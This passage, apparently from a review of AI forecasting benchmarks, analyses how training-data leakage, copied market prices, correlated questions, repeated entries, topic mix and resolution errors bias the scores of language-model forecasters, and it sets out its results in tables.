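|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 90 days on each side | 0.078 | 0.057 to 0.124 | 60 and 339 |
| 60 days on each side | 0.087 | 0.067 to 0.218 | 47 and 284 |
| 120 days on each side | 0.061 | 0.024 to 0.093 | 65 and 434 |
| Archived forecasts from GPT-5 Mini only | 0.086 | 0.063 to 0.136 | 60 and 339 |
| Archived forecasts made 10 to 75 days before resolution | 0.108 | 0.057 to 0.192 | 31 and 300 |
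| Placebo date, March 1, 2026 | 0.007 | −0.020 to 0.041 | 339 and 400 |
| Placebo date, April 1, 2026 | 0.030 | 0.004 to 0.065 | 285 and 404 |

The main weakness is the small number of questions before the cutoff. Extending the period from 90 to 120 days added only five, because the archive has few earlier questions that these models answered. Hausman and Rapson (2017) warn in *Regression Discontinuity in Time* that researchers doing this kind of study may have to use observations far from the cutoff, and that ignoring the links between observations over time can bias the result. Zhang and Stadie allowed for such links by grouping the questions by source and month when they calculated the confidence intervals. But 90 days and four sources give only about a dozen groups before the cutoff, and intervals based on so few groups can be too narrow.

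The placebo dates are another reason for caution. No training data ended on April 1, 2026, yet the test showed a significant jump of 0.030 there. Across all the placebo checks, including some with a DeepSeek model, the largest false jump was 0.048. The main estimate and the lower end of its confidence interval are both above that, but not by a wide margin.

The archived forecasts for later questions also tended to be made closer to the resolution date, which could have reduced GPT-5.5's lead after the cutoff and created a false jump. Restricting the comparison to forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead evened out this difference and raised the estimate to 0.108. The researchers chose this restriction after noticing the imbalance but before seeing the new result, and they kept the original estimate as their main one.

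A comparison with other current models instead of the archive did not confirm the finding. With MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, GPT-5.5's jump was 0.034, with a confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.070. These controls have January 2026 cutoffs, so they could have memorized many of the same outcomes from autumn 2025. Subtracting their scores would then remove some of GPT-5.5's leakage. The archive is the better reference, and the two results are compatible. Together, they make it likely that leakage improved GPT-5.5's answers to questions from just before its cutoff. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the twin experiment suggests that the inflation on those questions could be well below 0.078.

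### How much leakage the other tests could have missed

Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation in the other models they tested on forecasting. They checked three more models for jumps at each model's own cutoff, using the same MiniMax and Claude controls. They also compared five models with GPT-5, using July 2025 as the dividing line. They chose GPT-5 as the control in advance because its accuracy on clean questions was closest to that of Qwen3.5, their main target.

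The last column of the table gives the smallest effect that each test would probably have detected.

| Model | Test | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump at its cutoff | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jump at its cutoff | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump at its cutoff | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
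| GPT-5.5 | Jump at its cutoff | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 | Comparison with GPT-5 | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Comparison with GPT-5 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Comparison with GPT-5 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Comparison with GPT-5 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Comparison with GPT-5 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

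Even the most sensitive of these tests could easily have missed inflation of 0.03, which is still substantial. The results are evidence against very large leakage in some of the models, but they do not show that any model is free of it.

GPT-5.4 was also compared with archived forecasts, which gave a jump of 0.037. The confidence interval ran from −0.015 to 0.158, so the data are consistent both with no leakage and with more leakage than Zhang and Stadie found in GPT-5.5.

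The comparisons with GPT-5 show that the usual before-and-after check can mislead. Qwen3.5 did better on the earlier questions by 0.060 and MiniMax-M3 by 0.039, but subtracting GPT-5's change reduced these differences to 0.020 and zero. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 became significantly negative, which would mean that leakage had made their forecasts worse. More likely, GPT-5's accuracy declined faster than theirs would have without leakage, so the method subtracted too much. The same mismatch could have hidden leakage in other models.

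The match between GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 was also poor. On questions dated after February 2026, which neither model could have learned about, Qwen3.5's performance fell relative to GPT-5's by 0.015 points a month. The average dates of the earlier and later questions in the main comparison were 9.5 months apart. If the trend had held throughout, it would have changed the estimate by about 0.14, seven times the estimate. Zhang and Stadie use only the direction of this trend, which suggests that the comparison overstated Qwen3.5's inflation.

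Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, which is later than the July 2025 dividing line, so the model may have learned outcomes from both sides of the line. If leakage had improved its scores equally on both sides, the comparison would have shown no difference, and moving the line to another date within the training period would not have helped.

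## What bias remains when the outcome has not leaked

Even with every safeguard, a backtest can contain leakage too small to detect, and the order of its search results can reflect hindsight. A live test has neither problem. In both kinds of test, though, a system can score well for reasons other than skill, and some features of a test make a system look worse than it is.

### Copying the crowd

When a prediction market already has a good estimate, a system can score well by repeating it. ForecastBench deliberately gives entrants on its tournament leaderboard the market price. Good Judgment quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Of the model's 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly.

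A system can also find the market price by searching. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system did about as well as the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions. When explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

A model keeps what it learned in training even when the evaluation hides the market price. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model trained on such pages starts with the crowd's view, and two models with the same training cutoff may have learned different amounts of this material.

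Dominus measured how much the price helps by comparing baseline models that the institute runs with and without the price on the same questions. On the Brier Index, where always answering 0.5 scores 50, the models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9 on an average set of questions, so the models seem to have lowered their scores by adjusting it.

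A claim that AI matches human forecasters is circular if the AI copied their forecasts, though the copying may not matter to someone who only needs good probabilities.

### Does any forecaster beat the market?

Dominus also tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench does better than the market. By August 11, 2026, 527 forecasters had at least 50 resolved market questions. To see how much chance could have affected each forecaster's lead over the market, Dominus recalculated the lead on 2,000 random samples of that forecaster's questions. With so many forecasters, some would pass an ordinary significance test by luck, so Dominus corrected for multiple tests. After the correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market, none were significantly better, and the other 85 results were inconclusive.

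Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came closest. Dominus argues that it is fair to judge these two without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the human benchmark since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi AI, which the institute singled out because it led the same leaderboard.

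The test does not quite support Dominus's summary that no forecaster beat the price it was given. Forecasters saw the price from ten days before the deadline, but the benchmark scores them against the price on the deadline. The newer price was more accurate by 0.0076 Brier points, so a forecaster could improve slightly on the price in its prompt and still score worse than the newer one. In a simpler count without a significance test, 69 of 273 leaderboard entries scored better than they would have by copying the older price.

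With 2,000 samples, the smallest p-value the method can produce is 0.0005, but a single winner would have needed about 0.0001 to remain significant after the correction. This made no difference here, because 0.004 would have failed anyway. Dominus also sampled individual questions, although many depend on the same events, so the analysis probably underestimates the uncertainty.

The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because tournament systems have search and other tools. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed how much the price helps models.

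A forecast that is less accurate than the market can still contain information the market lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), by a group that develops forecasting systems, tested this on 370,972 ForecastBench forecasts from 25 rounds. The researchers predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a model's forecast together. Including the model's forecast improved the fit by about 0.001 nats (a unit of information) per forecast, and newer models added no more than older ones.

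Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats. The models added nothing on the 56 questions that the superforecasters answered, so easier questions do not explain the difference. But the human figure comes from a single round, and the confidence interval for the difference on those questions runs from 0.004 to 0.177.

The finding mainly concerns models that the institute runs itself. Systems from outside teams added slightly more, about 0.004 nats, but nearly all of that came from one round. The AIA Forecaster is a clearer exception. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur and colleagues report that its forecasts were worse than the market's, but that combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone.

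Paleka and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure a system's lead over the crowd. This shows whether a system beats the market, but not whether it copied the market price. When all systems answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each system's score doesn't change their ranking. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market beat all 130 model versions, and 14 of the top 15 had the market price in their prompts. Evaluators who provide the price can publish the score a system would get by copying it, as Dominus suggests, and test whether combining a system's forecasts with the price improves on the price alone.

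### Questions that are almost settled

Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, according to Dominus. Some of these are about unlikely events. For others, the answer is almost public by the forecast date, so a correct forecast takes little foresight even though nothing has leaked.

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.97 on 50 nearly settled questions and 0.7 on 50 uncertain ones. Its average Brier score will be about 0.03 on the first group and 0.21 on the second, or 0.12 overall. The easy questions almost halve its score. Comparing the forecaster with the market removes most of this advantage, because the market also does well on easy questions. But the comparison also makes forecasters look more alike, since nobody can improve much on a correct price of 0.97.

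In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues excluded markets with prices below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and those closing within 48 hours. The remaining questions were much harder. Initial market prices scored 0.215 on them, compared with about 0.077 for ForecastBench's deadline prices (lower is better). This filter is fair because it uses only prices from before the outcome.

A nearly settled question can also lower the score of a system that misjudges the decisive fact. One ForecastGym question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. The market's probability was 0.06. All four models had information about the limits, but three gave probabilities between 0.43 and 0.60.

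Removing extreme prices prevents the test from measuring how well a system forecasts rare events. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, studied such events in a simulated city, running each simulation 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 0.015, while the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30.

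### Many questions, one event

Suppose a test has 40 questions about whether the next government will adopt various policies, all with a forecast date before the election. Party A and party B each have a 50 percent chance of winning. Each policy has a 90 percent chance of going ahead if A wins and a 10 percent chance if B wins.

Before the election, the honest forecast for every question is 0.5. A bold forecaster could instead assume that A will win and answer 0.9 to every question, or assume that B will win and answer 0.1.

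| Forecast for all 40 questions | Expected Brier score if A wins | Expected Brier score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but will almost never come first, because one of the bold forecasters does much better whichever party wins. If A wins, an evaluator who treats the questions as independent will find that the lead of 0.16 is more than four standard errors from zero, even though it comes from one lucky guess about the election.

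The variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows how little evidence linked questions provide. It implies that n equally linked questions are worth this many independent ones:

Effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between a forecaster's errors on any two questions. It is 0.64 for the bold forecasters, so the 40 questions provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

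*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) measured a similar effect in a benchmark on industrial maintenance, where groups of about 45 questions share an underlying rule. The effective number of questions was about 40 times smaller than the actual number, which widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Questions about world events are probably less closely linked on average.

Adding more linked questions can create false confidence. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compared ways of forecasting demand in a marketplace. With 126 forecast errors for the market as a whole, no method was significantly better than the baseline. With tens of thousands of errors from separate forecasts for each buyer, almost every difference was significant. Some of these differences may be real, since forecasting for individual buyers is a different task. But a single change in demand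 can affect thousands of these forecasts, and the significance test did not account for that.

Some human forecasters bet strategically. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who described choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. They consider it unclear whether language models do this, because the models' answers are not very consistent. But a model can benefit without a strategy. If many models lean toward different candidates in an election, the one that happens to favor the winner may rank first.

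ForecastGym limits the problem by including at most one question per event. Evaluators who ask several questions per event can sample whole events when they calculate margins of error. Using several forecast dates also helps, because a bold guess then has to be right repeatedly.

### More entries, more luck

A team that enters many systems is more likely to have one that does well by chance. FutureSearch's backtest figures imply that the difference between two systems' scores on the 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament would have a standard error of about 0.0036 Brier points. If a team entered ten equally good versions and chance affected each independently, each score would have a standard error of about 0.0025, and the best version would look about 0.004 better than it was. The best of 100 would look about 0.006 better, which is more than half the lead that FutureSearch considers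 substantial. The effect is smaller when the versions make many of the same errors.

ForecastBench's results fit this pattern. Dominus found that about 90 of the 527 forecasters were not clearly worse than the market. Two of them beat it in an uncorrected test, about as many as would by chance if all 90 were exactly as good as the market.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that submissions from one company, Torchcast, held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. Torchcast may just have a good method, but a leaderboard is easier to interpret if each team names its main entry in advance and the organizers show how many others it submitted.

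Metaculus's spring tournament had 173 bots, 62 of which Metaculus ran itself. In its analysis, Metaculus warns that comparing more individuals increases the chance of ranking one wrongly through luck. It ranks bots by total score instead of average score, which makes it harder to win with a few lucky forecasts. Two bots had averages high enough for the top five, but one answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, and the other answered 137 and finished 21st.

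Testing the winner again on new questions, much as Metaculus does with its bot team, is the most direct remedy.

### How far a score applies to other questions

An accurate score on one set of questions may be a poor guide to performance on others. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of the 6,402 questions in an early ForecastBench collection came from a single database of political violence. Just over half of the collection's Polymarket questions were about sports.

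The choice of topics can affect a score more than the choice of model. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. It would score about 0.139 on a test with 80 percent weather questions and 20 percent sports questions, and about 0.189 with the shares reversed. That difference of about 0.05 is more than five times the largest they found in paired comparisons of Claude models.

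The choice of topics also affects comparisons with the market. In ForecastGym, the models came within 0.004 Brier points of the market on standard sports bets, and almost all of their overall deficit came from other questions. A test using only sports would have made the models look about as good as the market.

Question format may also matter. In the spring tournament, Metaculus's bot team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions but better on numerical ones, though only 21 questions were numerical.

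Questions that resolve quickly dominate most results because slower ones take too long to resolve. Lee and colleagues avoided the wait by using simulations, which also let them separate a model's errors from unavoidable uncertainty. In the simulated city, the models' avoidable error on numerical forecasts rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. In a strategy game, the models often set the upper ends of their long-range forecasts too low. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Forecasts of historical US measles cases showed the same weakness.

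Longer forecasts do not always score worse. ForecastGym's models did better on questions with 10 to 14 days to go than on those with 2 to 5 days, but the shorter group had only 21 questions, which may have been harder.

Rankings may carry over better than scores. Models' rankings on the simulated worlds correlated at 0.90 with their rankings on FutureEval and at 0.86 with those on Prophet Arena. Much of this agreement could reflect general ability, because the correlations were no longer clearly above zero after Lee and colleagues accounted for the models' results on other benchmarks.

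The choice of questions can also affect predictions about progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, reports two projections of when AI would match top human forecasters, both made before the recent near-ties. The projection based on ForecastBench was November 2026, and the one based on FutureEval was June 2027 for simple bots. The review attributes the difference partly to the questions and partly to the systems' tools. Publishing separate scores by topic, format and time to resolution would let readers focus on the questions closest to their own.

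### Problems that make a system look worse

Comparing a system with a market price that is newer than its information makes the system look worse, so *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares closed-book models with the last market price before each model's cutoff. If nobody had placed a bet by then, it uses the market's starting price, which is 0.5 by default. This can make the model look better than it is, because 0.5 is easy to beat on many questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a live benchmark, uses the market price at the forecast deadline, which is a fair reference for systems that can search until then.

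Wrongly resolved questions also worsen the scores of good forecasts. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 percent for questions resolved by an AI search tool. At those rates, a forecaster with perfect foresight would get a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.05 instead of 0.

Such errors in resolution can also reward excessive caution. Paleka and colleagues show this for the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Under their simplified assumptions, if 2 percent of the answers are wrong, a well-calibrated forecaster would score best by keeping every forecast between about 4 and 96 percent. The obvious remedy is to check the resolutions by hand, especially where several good forecasters were confidently wrong.

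| Bias | Effect on a system | Measured or calculated size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied crowd forecasts | Flatters | About 16 Brier Index points for baseline models | Hide the price, or publish the score for copying it |
| Nearly settled outcomes | Usually flatters, but can hurt a system that misjudges a decisive fact | Half of ForecastBench's market prices are within 0.05 of 0 or 1 | Exclude extreme prices and questions about to close |
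| Linked outcomes | Flatters lucky bold forecasters and hurts honest ones | 40 questions worth about 1.5 in the example | Use one question per event and several forecast dates |
| Repeated entries | Flatters the best entry and hurts teams with only one | About 0.004 Brier points for the best of ten independent entries | Name a main entry in advance and test the winner again |
| Mix of topics | Can flatter or hurt | About 0.05 Brier points in the weather and sports example | Publish scores by topic |
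| Short time to resolution | Usually flatters if readers apply the score to long-range forecasts | Avoidable error rose from 0.028 to 0.050 in one simulation | Publish scores by time to resolution |
| Market price newer than the system's information | Hurts | 0.0076 Brier points for a ten-day difference on ForecastBench | Use a price from the same date |
| Wrongly resolved questions | Hurts, especially confident systems | 0.01 to 0.05 Brier points for perfect forecasts | Check resolutions by hand |
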